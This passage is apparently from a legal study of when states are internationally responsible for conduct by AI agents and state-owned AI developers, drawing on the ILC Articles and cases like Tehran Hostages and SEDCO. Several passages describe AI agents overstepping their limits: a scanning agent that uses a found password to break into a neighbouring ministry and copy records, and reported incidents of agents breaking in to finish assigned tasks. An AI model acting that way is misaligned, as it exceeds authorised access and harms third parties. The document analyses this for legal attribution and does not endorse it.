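The Commission expressly excluded from Article 7 private persons whose conduct is attributable to the state only because they act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). A soldier is part of the state whether or not he obeys orders, but a contractor is connected to it only through those instructions or that control. If the contractor acts outside them, that conduct may not be attributable to the state.

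The Commission wrote that a state which gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs generally does not assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. If they do something unauthorised, the Commission asks whether that conduct "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it".

The word "incidental" is unfortunate because it supports attribution here, while earlier in the same commentary the Commission excluded conduct that was "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and had escaped the state's control. The two passages are probably compatible. If a government tells a contractor to inspect a building, he might break a lock to get in, which he does for the sake of the job, or he might also steal the petty cash, which the job only gave him the opportunity to do.

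However, if the state has effective control of the operation, the contractor's conduct is attributable to the state even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. The state is then in nearly the same position as if its own soldiers had acted.

The Appeals Chamber in *Tadić* went further and thought that the reasoning behind the rule on disobedient officials should also apply to an organised group under a state's overall control, whether or not the state had requested each of the group's acts. But the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, so a claimant would have difficulty relying on the Chamber's view.

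### One agent, four deployments

Suppose a government wants to know whether its electricity grid is secure. Somebody gives an AI agent a list of the grid's network addresses, tells it to scan them for weaknesses, and forbids it to touch anything else. The agent discovers that some of the equipment exchanges data with a server at a neighbouring country's energy ministry. It finds a password in a file, logs in to that server and copies the ministry's staff records. The agent, its instructions and the damage are the same in each row of the table.

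| Who runs the agent | Is the break-in an act of the state? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A military cyber unit | Yes | The unit is a state organ (Article 4), and disobeyed instructions are no defence (Article 7). |
| A company with a statutory power to inspect the grid's network | Yes, if it was using that power | Articles 5 and 7 |
| A contractor that officials have told to do the scan | Probably not, unless the break-in was incidental to the scan or officials had effective control | Article 8 |
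| A developer testing its own model | No, unless the state adopts it later | No other ground of attribution applies. |

Under Article 7, the list of permitted addresses does not help the government in the military unit's case. The government might instead plead force majeure. Article 23, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook, excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with its obligation. The state loses the excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or it assumed the risk. It has probably done both if its unit connected an autonomous agent to a live network. Live Science reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its tests found problems with staying within the scope of a task, so a government could hardly now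 call such behaviour unforeseen.

The company in the second row must hold a real public power. An ordinary security scan is not enough, because any business can buy one. A statute that lets the company inspect grid operators' networks without their consent would probably be enough. The statute need not authorise the break-in, since Article 7 covers conduct that exceeds authority. But the company must have been using its power when the agent broke into the ministry. If the agent had been checking the company's own payroll system and got into the ministry from there, the break-in would be private. Likewise, if the law empowers a firm to pursue intruders into foreign computers and its model attacks a server that the contract does not cover, the attack is still an act of the state.

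The contractor is the difficult case. The government would argue that its instructions were lawful, that it had forbidden what happened, and that it did not assume the risk of disobedience. The claimant would reply that the agent logged in to the ministry's server to complete the scan, so the login was incidental to the mission. This argument is stronger for AI agents than it usually is for people. A human contractor who does something he wasn't hired to do often has a purpose of his own, such as theft. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent broke in to get what it needed for its assigned task, and much of what agents do wrong may be similar.

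Even so, a tribunal would probably decide for the government here. The government listed the addresses and excluded all others, and the limits of an instruction matter under Article 8, unlike under Article 7. The claimant's case is weaker on the copied staff records than on the login, because the scan did not require copying them. The claimant would have a stronger case if officials had asked the contractor to find every possible way into the grid and had set no limits. Attribution would also be likely if officials had run the scan closely enough to have effective control of it.

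The developer in the last row is in the same position as OpenAI in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. OpenAI had no public power and apparently no instruction from a state, so the agent had no state authority to exceed.

It makes sense to treat the developer differently from the military unit, since the government had nothing to do with the developer's scan. The difference between the unit and the contractor is harder to defend. The government wanted the same scan and gave the agent the same instructions, but it is responsible to its neighbour for the unit's scan and probably not for the contractor's. Spain's point about proof applies to contractors too, because a foreign government can rarely find out what officials told them. A government that expects trouble also has a reason to hire a contractor and put proper instructions in writing.

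The usual justification is that a contractor has its own managers and staff and makes its own decisions. A government that hires a plumber should not be internationally responsible for everything he does in the building. This reasoning is sound when the contractor really does make decisions, but weaker when its staff do little more than pass the government's request to a model. In such cases, a tribunal could treat an agent's overreach as incidental to the mission unless the contractor had changed the task or pursued some purpose of its own. That would narrow the gap without amending Article 8, though it would be difficult to reconcile fully with the Commission's statement about risk, and no tribunal appears to have ruled on the point.

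### The Tehran hostages

A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the conduct has begun. Under Article 11, conduct not otherwise attributable to a state becomes its act if, and to the extent that, the state "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (1980) ruled on the case while the hostages were still captive, and it divided the events into two phases.

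In the first phase, on 4 November 1979, militants took about three hours to overrun the embassy and took its staff hostage. The militants had no official status, and the Court did not find enough evidence that any state organ had charged them with the operation. Ayatollah Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening, but the Court held that this did not change the "initially independent and unofficial character" of the attack, so the attack was not Iran's act. Iran still breached its own obligation to protect the embassy, because its authorities did nothing to stop the militants. Iranian authorities had promptly freed the ambassador and his staff after a similar attack in February.

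The second phase began once the militants held the building. On 5 November the foreign minister declared that the students had the government's "endorsement and support", and Khomeini made his approval clear at a reception in Qom. Two days later Khomeini forbade officials to meet President Carter's special representatives. On 17 November he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. He made an exception only for women and black hostages who had not spied. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy and repeatedly endorsed it.

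The Court held that the continuing occupation and detention became acts of Iran, and the militants its agents, once Khomeini and other state organs had approved the situation and decided to continue it. The Court gave particular weight to the decree, by which Iran used the hostages to put pressure on the American government. By then Iran was pursuing its own policy through the militants as well as approving of what they had done.

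The judgment did not settle whether the decree also made Iran responsible for the original attack. This made no practical difference, because Iran was already responsible for failing to prevent the attack. The Commission thought there was good reason to give an unequivocal and unqualified adoption retroactive effect. It relied on the Lighthouses arbitration of 1956, which concerned a breach of a concession that Crete had begun while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire. The tribunal held Greece liable, partly because Greece had endorsed the breach and continued it. Retroactivity would matter more after an AI incident if the developer's home state had not failed in any duty of its own, because no state would be responsible for the break-in if adoption applied only to the future.

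### Approval without adoption

In 1980 the Court used words such as "approval" and "endorsement", which the Commission considered too broad for a general rule because governments often approve of what others have done without accepting responsibility for it. Article 11 therefore requires a state to identify the conduct and make it its own, clearly and unequivocally, although a tribunal can infer this from what the state does. Silence would not normally be enough. But a government can adopt conduct it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, if it clearly accepts responsibility.

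A 2020 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, reproduced on the legal website lagen.nu, shows how demanding this is. In 2004, on a NATO-sponsored language course in Budapest, an Azerbaijani officer murdered an Armenian officer and tried to kill another. A Hungarian court sentenced him to life in prison. Hungary sent him home in 2012 to serve the rest of his sentence, but the president of Azerbaijan pardoned him within hours. The Azerbaijani authorities promoted him to major in a public ceremony, paid him eight years' salary and gave him the use of a flat.

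According to the case note *Makuchyan and Minasyan v Azerbaijan and Hungary*, the Court held by six votes to one that Azerbaijan was not responsible for a murder committed by an officer. The murder was not attributable to Azerbaijan under Article 7 because the officer had made a private decision to kill outside training hours. The Court had no doubt that Azerbaijan had approved and endorsed the crimes, but found that it had not clearly adopted them, since the rewards given to the officer could be understood as making up for a trial that the authorities considered unfair. The Court held unanimously that releasing him violated the right to life.

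It is hard to see what more Azerbaijan could have done, short of announcing that it had committed the murder. The judges accepted that there was little case law and that the rule might develop, and they wrote that the case was not fully comparable to the Tehran case. An especially important difference seems to be that Iran could have ended the hostages' detention on any day and chose to continue it. A government can reward a murderer, but it cannot continue a murder once the victim is dead. On this view, adoption by conduct is much easier to prove when the wrongful act is still going on.

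### How a government might adopt an AI crossing

Suppose a private developer's agent, acting on its own, breaks into a foreign health ministry and copies patient records, which a treaty forbids. The break-in would be a crossing, meaning an event in which a model or its developer does what a red line forbids. These facts alone do not make it an act of the developer's home state. The home government then learns of the break-in.

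The government might start by using the stolen records. In 2002 the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the position of peacekeepers in Bosnia who took custody of a suspect, Dragan Nikolić, after unknown individuals seized him in neighbouring Yugoslavia and brought him across the border. The tribunal held that the peacekeepers and the prosecutor were a "mere beneficiary" of the abduction and had not adopted it. By analogy, an intelligence agency that reads stolen records has not adopted the theft. The analogy is imperfect, because the peacekeepers' mandate obliged them to hand Nikolić over, while no mandate obliges an agency to read a foreign country's medical files. But Article 14 also favours the government. Under that article, a breach that is not continuing occurs when the act is performed, even if its effects continue, and the copies are probably an effect of a break-in that has ended.

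The government would come closer to adoption if it refused to delete the records after a complaint and, in a step resembling Khomeini's decree, announced that it would keep them until the other country made some concession. It would come closer still if the agent remained inside the health ministry's network and officials ordered the developer to leave it there. Article 8 already covers the access that continues after such an order. Whether the state had also adopted the original break-in would depend on how clearly it had taken over the whole operation. The Commission's commentary does not require an adoption to be public, but a secret order would be difficult to discover and easy to describe as something less than adoption.

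Buying the model and deploying it in a ministry would not amount to adoption. Azerbaijan promoted a murderer within its own army, and this did not make the murder the state's act, so a software contract is unlikely to have a greater effect. But whatever the model does for the ministry is an act of the state under Articles 4 and 7. And if the ministry knew about the break-in when it bought the model, a plea of force majeure after another break-in would almost certainly fail.

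A government's public defence of the break-in may amount to adoption, depending on the words. If a minister says that the company was right to expose the health ministry's secrets, this is approval, not adoption. The government adopts the break-in if the minister says "we did this, and we had every right to", because this acknowledges the conduct and claims it as the government's own. A government may also adopt only part of the conduct, for example by claiming credit for copying the records while disowning the deletion of others.

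Such a statement could help a claimant who suspects secret instructions but cannot prove them. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires. Argentina accused Israel of complicity. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, neither admitted nor denied it and called the captors a "volunteer group". The Commission thought they might have been acting for Israel all along, and wrote that later adoption can resolve doubts about whether Article 8 applies. The case also shows that a careful government can avoid making the statement a claimant needs.

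Adopted conduct is wrongful only if it breaches the adopting state's own obligations. If the government in the example had not joined the treaty, it could adopt the break-in as its own without breaching the treaty's red line, though it might still breach an older rule such as respect for sovereignty.

The American government's reactions to the incidents of 2026 fall far short of adoption. According to the Los Angeles Times, FBI director Kash Patel called autonomous hacking "the new frontier" and suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Neither official accepted the break-ins as acts of the United States. A decision not to prosecute does less for a wrongdoer than a pardon, and even the pardon in the Azerbaijani case was not adoption. That pardon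 did breach one of Azerbaijan's own obligations, however, and a government that let developers off entirely might face a similar complaint.

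## State-owned, state-run and nationalized AI developers

Some governments own companies that build AI models, and a few run the laboratories themselves. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund launched the AI company HUMAIN in 2025, and a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government makes the Falcon models. In 2026, people in Washington discussed whether the US government should buy shares in private developers or take them over.

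International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state that owns it. To attribute the company's conduct to that state, an injured state therefore usually needs much the same evidence as it would need for a private developer. If a laboratory is part of the state's own structure, however, nearly everything it does is an act of the state.

### Developers that are organs of the state

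Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Organs include any person or entity that has that status in domestic law, so a ministry's AI team or an army's software unit qualifies.

A state is also responsible for the acts of its regional and local bodies. After the Second World War, an arbitral commission held Italy responsible for applying the peace treaty in Sicily, even though the regional government had issued the disputed decree. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national, the International Court of Justice wrote that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the international undertakings of the United States.

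The commercial acts of a state organ are also acts of the state. Under Article 5, by contrast, a company with public powers acts for the state only when it uses them. If a government laboratory sells access to its model, the sales are acts of the state, and so is an intrusion that the laboratory's agent commits while working for a paying customer. In Noble Ventures v. Romania (2005), the arbitrators saw no reason to exclude commercial acts from attribution, partly because there is no common understanding of which acts are governmental. A state organ's breach of contract is not always a breach of international law, however. A customer whose subscription the laboratory cancels would still need to identify an international obligation that the cancellation breached.

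A government cannot take a body out of Article 4 by changing its label. The Commission wrote in its commentary that a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that "does in truth act as one of its organs". In some countries "the government" means only the head of state and the cabinet, and in others the police are legally independent of the executive, but the Commission considered that bodies excluded in these ways can still be organs. If domestic law does not settle the question, the body's powers, its relations with other public bodies and the country's practice are relevant.

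Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is probably an organ of the United Arab Emirates. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which the Abu Dhabi government created to direct the emirate's research, and Abu Dhabi is a territorial unit of the Emirates. A claimant would still have to check whether the laws behind the institute give it any real independence. The institute has published many Falcon models for anyone to download. Publishing them is its own act, but if a criminal in another country uses a downloaded copy to rob a bank, the robbery is not an act of the Emirates.

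Publicly built national models can be harder to classify. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Swiss law gives both universities autonomy and their own legal personality. Their legal personality does little to show that they are not state organs, because ministries and state commissions sometimes have it too. Their autonomy is a better argument for Switzerland, since the government does not tell professors how to train a language model. The Commission treated police forces as part of the state despite their independence from ministers, but the police exercise public powers, and training a language model does not require any. Because it does not, Article 5 would also be of little use to a claimant if a tribunal decided that the universities were not organs.

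### Complete dependence on the state

A body that is not an organ under domestic law can still be a de facto organ. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so controlled by it, that it would be right to equate them with an American organ. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court described the test as "complete dependence", meaning that the group is ultimately just an instrument of the state, and added that such a finding must be exceptional.

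Complete dependence is harder to prove than effective control, but it makes the whole body part of the state, whereas effective control connects the state to only one operation. The claimant therefore does not have to show that officials knew about the particular intrusion, and the state cannot plead that the body exceeded its authority.

Neither the contras nor the Bosnian Serb army met the test. The Court inferred that the contras were partly dependent on the United States because Washington had selected their leaders, but it treated this as only one aspect of the relationship. In the later case, the Court took the Bosnian Serb leaders' disagreements with Belgrade about strategy as a sign of limited but real independence. By this reasoning, a government does not turn a developer into a state organ just by appointing its board.

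A public dispute with the government, such as a lawsuit against it, would also be strong evidence of a developer's independence. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes what happened after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never before applied to an American company. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it.

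An AI developer would most plausibly depend on a state for computing power. Suppose a company trains all its models on a state-owned supercomputer and would have to close without it. The company is completely dependent on the state economically, but its managers may still decide which models to train, whom to hire and where to sell. The Court's test requires control as well as dependence, so this company would probably not be a de facto organ.

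A front company would be much more likely to count as part of the state. An intelligence agency might register a small AI business, staff it with its own officers and use it to rent foreign servers for its AI agents. If the business made no decisions of its own, everything it did would be an act of the state, including an intrusion that none of the officers had planned.

### Why ownership is not enough

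The Commission's commentary on Article 8 treats state-owned companies as separate from the state, even though the state owns them and in that sense controls them. Their conduct is therefore presumed not to be attributable to the state unless they are exercising governmental authority under Article 5. Creating a company by special law does not by itself make its conduct attributable to the state. The Commission recognised an exception where the company's separate existence is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion".

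The rule that state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state follows the ordinary principle that a company and its shareholders are different persons. It also keeps state responsibility within manageable limits. Baetens reports in *Lifting the Corporate Veil between China and its State-Owned Enterprises* that China's central government owns more than 51,000 enterprises, which employ over 20 million people. In 2017, Sweden owned all or part of about 48 companies, which had about 137,000 employees. If ownership were enough, Sweden would be internationally responsible for what all those employees did at work.

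Baetens also found that the Commission did not treat state-owned companies as a major topic when drafting the ILC Articles. The commentary on Article 4 does not mention them. The rule therefore rests on a fairly short passage and a few decisions, most of them from the tribunal that heard American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution.

The Commission's main example of conduct that was not attributable to a state is the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. 309-129-3* (1987), in a case that the American company SEDCO brought against the National Iranian Oil Company. The Commission describes the case as a de facto seizure of property by a state-owned oil company. Iran's ownership of the company did not make the seizure Iran's act, because there was no proof that Iran had used that ownership to direct the seizure.

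By contrast, the tribunal held Iran responsible in Foremost Tehran v. Iran (1986). Foremost, an American company, had a minority stake in an Iranian dairy business in which Iranian state bodies together held the majority. After the revolution, the dairy stopped paying Foremost its cash dividends. The tribunal examined who the shareholders were and the board's composition and behavior. It found that Iran had interfered with Foremost's property rights, but not that it had expropriated the shares. The Commission cites the case as an example of a state using its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result".

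Iran had a controlling stake in both the oil company and the dairy. The cases came out differently because only Foremost could show that the state had used its control to bring about the conduct at issue. A victim of an AI developer's conduct would have to show the same. Proof that a ministry owns every share in the developer would help, but the victim would also need evidence such as a board resolution, a letter from the ministry or a sudden change of policy after officials joined the board.

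In a 1989 decision on a claim by Phillips Petroleum, the tribunal this time attributed the National Iranian Oil Company's conduct to Iran. An Iranian law of 1974 had vested the nation's petroleum rights in the company. The tribunal observed that a state may act through bodies outside its formal structure, and that their conduct is the state's when they use governmental powers that domestic law has given them. The company could therefore act for Iran when it exercised those rights and for itself otherwise.

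State ownership by itself proves little about whether a company's conduct counts as an act of the state. For example, Bank Tejarat, which the Iranian government owned, took control of a building that belonged to American claimants. In 1985, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that the bank had neither acted on the government's instructions nor performed governmental functions.

The agreement that set up the tribunal defined "Iran" to include any entity that the Iranian government controlled, so an American company could bring a claim directly against the oil company. A claimant could therefore be paid even if it failed to attribute the oil company's conduct to Iran. This may have put less pressure on the tribunal to extend the rules on attribution than a court would face if the injured state had nobody else to sue. The Commission nevertheless treated the decisions as a statement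 of general law.

Hertzberg v. Finland (1982), cited in the same commentary, is harder to reconcile with the rule. The UN Human Rights Committee was considering complaints about censorship by the Finnish Broadcasting Company. It started from the premise that Finland was responsible for the company because the state owned 90 per cent of it and had placed it under specific government control. This is close to attribution by ownership, but the Committee did not analyse the point, and broadcasting was under much tighter public control than most industries.

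### How investment tribunals have adapted the test

Investment tribunals have considered state-owned companies many times. The tribunals are not bound by one another's decisions, and they disagree about how much state control an investor has to prove.

Several tribunals have applied the International Court of Justice's test of effective control, including those in Jan de Nul v. Egypt, White Industries v. India and Tulip v. Turkey. In Tulip, the tribunal accepted that a Turkish state housing agency could control the board of Emlak, the company that had terminated the investor's contract. But any majority shareholder may push a company to protect its commercial interests, so the investor also had to show that the agency had used its control for a sovereign purpose, which the investor failed to do.

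The distinction in Tulip is useful for AI. If a state-owned developer's board releases a model early because a competitor is about to release one, the directors appointed by the government are acting as any other shareholder's directors would. If they tell the company to collect data on foreign dissidents, they are pursuing a state aim.

The tribunal in Bayindir v. Pakistan took a looser approach. A Turkish construction company was building a motorway for Pakistan's National Highway Authority, which terminated the contract after the government had expressly cleared the decision. The tribunal attributed the termination to Pakistan under Article 8. It recognised that other courts might require more control in cases about armed intervention, but did not think their approach always suited "the realities of international economic law". The tribunal in Deutsche Bank v. Sri Lanka followed this reasoning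 in a case where a state-owned company had begun the programme in dispute under a government directive.

Other tribunals have treated state ownership as sufficient. In Maffezini v. Spain, the tribunal presumed that a regional development company was acting for Spain because the state owned at least 51 per cent of it. Tribunals in Salini v. Morocco, RFCC v. Morocco and Helnan v. Egypt also relied on ownership or corporate control.

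These last four cases are weaker authority than they look, because the tribunals were deciding whether they had jurisdiction. At that stage an investor generally only has to make a plausible case that the state is responsible. When the Maffezini tribunal reached the merits, it examined the development company's acts one by one. It treated the company's advice to the investor as commercial, but attributed to Spain the company's transfer of money out of the investor's account without his consent. This is much closer to the approach in Phillips and SEDCO than to a rule based on majority ownership.

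Bayindir is the most helpful decision for a state injured by a state-owned AI developer, since a government may well clear its company's sensitive projects in advance. A minister who approves a plan to run agents inside foreign networks has approved the wrongful act itself, and the company presumably could not have gone ahead if the government had refused. But Bayindir would not help with an unplanned intrusion, because nobody could have cleared it.

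The decision may have little application outside investment law. A lower standard of control for economic disputes is hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's refusal in 2007 to vary the test according to the nature of the wrongful act. A better defence of the result in Bayindir, and one that would stay within the ordinary rules, is that an owner's express clearance is good evidence that it directed the conduct.

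### The World Trade Organization's public body test

The World Trade Organization (WTO) restricts subsidies that come from a government or "any public body". The United States has argued that a company is a public body if the government controls it, for example through a majority of its shares. In 2011, in a dispute about American duties on Chinese goods, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this view. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. It accepted the American finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, but rejected the same finding about state-owned suppliers of materials such as steel, because that finding relied mainly on ownership.

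The WTO test is worded similarly to Article 5, but an investigating authority applying it looks at the company's character and its relationship with the government, while a tribunal applying Article 5 looks at what the company was doing at the time of the act. The Appellate Body confirmed in 2019 that the authority does not have to connect a governmental function to each transaction. An apparently ordinary loan from a bank that counts as a public body may therefore be a subsidy.

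A finding that a developer is a public body also has narrower consequences. If a state-owned developer sold computing power to local industry at a loss, such a finding could help another country justify duties on that industry's exports. It would not make the state responsible if the developer's agent broke into a hospital.

Trade treaties have their own definitions of a state-owned enterprise, several of which Baetens compares. The Trans-Pacific Partnership covers companies in which a state owns more than half of the share capital, controls more than half of the votes or can appoint most of the board. The later agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada adds companies that a government can control through a minority stake. These definitions determine which companies a treaty's trade rules cover, and do not attribute the companies' conduct to the state. But negotiators of an AI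 treaty could borrow one and agree on a special rule that each state is responsible for every developer that fits it. Claimants would then not need evidence of how a government had used its shares.

### Six kinds of developer

The table assumes that the developer's own staff run the model.

| Developer | Likely article | What a claimant must still prove | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | 4 | That the staff were acting officially | Technology Innovation Institute, probably |
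| Government-owned laboratory that a contractor runs | 5, or 8 for work that officials order | That the work used a delegated public power, or was what officials had ordered | Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT project |
| Wholly state-owned company | 8, or 5 if it has public powers | That the state used its ownership to bring about the act, or that the company was using public powers | HUMAIN at its launch |
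| Private company with a state minority stake or veto share | 8 | That officials used the stake or veto to direct the act | ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary |
| Private company under compulsory production orders | 8 | That the order covered the act | None known; the June 2026 directive to Anthropic is similar in some ways |
| Nationalized developer that remains a separate company | 8, or 5 | The same as for any state-owned company | None known |

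The United States owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, but private contractors run them and employ the scientists. American law does not let private companies make nuclear weapons for themselves, so designing one is clearly governmental work, and Article 5 should apply. Argonne, a civilian laboratory that a University of Chicago company runs for the Department of Energy, develops models for scientific research in its AuroraGPT project. Private companies build such models too, so a claimant would have more difficulty with Article 5 there and would look for evidence that the department instructed the conduct.

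The contractor at Los Alamos is probably too independent of the government to be a de facto organ, which would require complete dependence. A group of outside organisations, including the University of California, formed it and has a say in its management. One could still argue that it is a de facto organ, because it exists only to run the laboratory and the government funds it and owns the buildings.

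HUMAIN began in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. In October 2025 the fund and Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, announced a plan for Aramco to take a significant minority stake while the fund kept the majority. The plan would make little difference to the state's control, since the state also owns nearly all of Aramco. HUMAIN's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, matters more for attribution because he is also the prime minister. If he ordered HUMAIN's engineers to enter a foreign network, Saudi Arabia could hardly claim that he acted only as company chairman. If there were no such order and HUMAIN was not using a public power, an intrusion by its agent would probably be the company's own act.

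Chinese developers have several kinds of owner. China Telecom, which the central government controls, trains its own TeleChat models. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, raised money from investment funds connected with local governments before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder controlled the company when it became famous in early 2025. Ownership can change, so a claimant would need to know who owned what when the wrongful act occurred.

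A small stake with a veto can give a government more influence than a large passive one, but a veto is mostly a power to stop things. A state does not direct a project merely because its director could have blocked it and did not. If board records showed that the director had made approval of the company's budget conditional on an operation abroad, the stake would be evidence of direction.

States also invest in other countries' developers. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in a 2025 funding round for Anthropic. It would be implausible to hold Qatar responsible for what Anthropic's models do on that basis, and there seems to be no reason to treat a shareholder differently just because it is the developer's home state.

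Under a compulsory production order, the state openly tells a private company what to do. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to government orders. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report information such as safety test results, but not to make them produce anything. If a government ordered a company to train a model, the company would be training it on the state's instructions, which would matter if a red line banned the training itself. If the red line applied only to what models do, the order to train would not make a later intrusion by the model an act of the state, unless the order also covered the intrusion.

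A state's instructions to a developer can have effects abroad. According to Fried, Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

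In suspending foreign users, Anthropic was clearly a private company acting on a state's instructions. The wider shutdown was probably incidental to the order, since Anthropic had no other way to comply. A foreign customer with a treaty right to continued access could therefore attribute the loss of service to the United States. It could also complain about the directive itself, which is an act of a state organ under Article 4. The United States would probably reply that the treaty lets it protect its national security. None of this would make Anthropic's other conduct that summer attributable to the United States.

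### Whether Washington or Beijing will nationalize developers

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made nationalization a more serious topic in 2026. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the far end of a scale and predicts that Washington would move along it in stages. The government would first demand information through reporting rules and model tests, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and then bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. Seizure would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

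The essay names four developments that could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on the most advanced models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Washington also has good reasons to hesitate. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, and the leading developers are bound by many contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy.

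Some American politicians have nevertheless mentioned more direct measures. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. In June, Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in leading developers, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Such a minority stake would put a developer in the fourth row of the table. Trump's interest in shares would by itself do very little to help a foreign state attribute the developer's conduct to the United States.

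According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Beijing is less likely to seize its developers than many American analysts assume, because it can already steer them through licensing, procurement and access to computing power. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make these companies successful. In a crisis, the essay suggests, Beijing would probably begin with measures like closer Communist Party supervision and direct administrative instructions, and would formally nationalize only a company that was both essential and unmanageable.

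Attributing a particular act to China under the ILC Articles takes more than the general claim, often made by American analysts, that Chinese developers are already nationalized in all but name. China could easily instruct a private developer to attack a foreign network, but a claimant would have to prove that it did. The Communist Party's role may help with part of the proof. The Commission accepted that practice as well as law can determine who a state's organs are, and the Party directs much of Chinese government, so a claimant could argue that an instruction from a Party committee was an instruction from the state. This seems right where the committee was directing public policy, but less obviously so for a committee of employees inside a private company.

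Fried thinks the main issue between Washington and the developers is who has authority over important security capabilities, regardless of who owns them. Trump's June order encourages voluntary early access to new models, but according to The Cairo Review, developers reportedly now feel officials expect it.

Closer cooperation with a state can make a developer's conduct attributable to it without any change of ownership. In June there were reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. If the agency's officers used the model to break into a Chinese ministry, the engineers' work on the operation would probably be attributable to the United States along with the break-in, because the engineers would be working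 under the agency's direction.

### What nationalization would change

If a government seized a developer and merged it into a ministry, attribution would be simple because the developer would be a state organ. Its commercial work, its mistakes and the acts of its disobedient agents would all be attributed to the state. The parties would then argue mainly about whether the conduct breached an obligation, such as a disputed duty to respect sovereignty in other countries' networks.

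A government might prefer to buy or seize an AI developer's shares and leave the company in place, since the company would keep its contracts, staff and licences. The same engineers would then run the same agents for the same customers. If one of the agents broke into a foreign server without anybody's knowledge, a tribunal that followed SEDCO would probably hold that the intrusion was the company's own act, not the state's. Nationalization would then not have strengthened the injured state's claim against the government.

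Governments usually take over companies to control them, and one that nationalized an AI developer for security reasons would probably appoint its managers, set its research goals and give it tasks. This would leave the kind of evidence of state direction that was missing in SEDCO. The nationalization law might also give the company public powers. If it vested the nation's right to develop the most advanced models in the company, as Iran's 1974 law did with petroleum rights, Article 5 would cover much of the company's core work, including work that officials had not ordered.

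On balance, nationalizing an AI developer would make its conduct easier to attribute to the state when the government used the company for its own purposes, but would have little effect on attribution for accidents in ordinary commercial work. Governments would therefore have an incentive to keep the developer as a separate company and put few instructions in writing. The Commission's exception for companies used for evasion limits this strategy, but a claimant would have to prove that evasion was the purpose, and a government could usually point to ordinary reasons for keeping a successful company intact.

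The date of the takeover would also matter. If an agent had broken into a foreign network a month earlier, buying the developer would not by itself make the break-in an act of the state. But the state would quickly learn about any continuing access, and could become responsible for it by telling the company to maintain it.

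## The state's own duty to prevent a private crossing

A developer's home state can be internationally responsible even if nothing the developer did counts as an act of that state. In 1918 a dismissed employee shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico. The authorities knew who the killer was but made little effort to catch him. In 1925 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for its own failure to pursue the murderer, not as an accomplice to the murder.

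The same reasoning could apply after an AI crossing. A claimant might argue that officials ignored a warning about a dangerous model, left an AI agent running after they learned what it was doing, or never tried to punish the developer. These are omissions by state organs, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the state instructed or controlled the developer. But it must show that an international obligation required the officials to act.

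Most such obligations require due diligence, meaning reasonable effort rather than success. In an early case, the privately owned Laird shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the Alabama, for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials were so slow to act that the ship left in July 1862. It captured or destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had not used due diligence.

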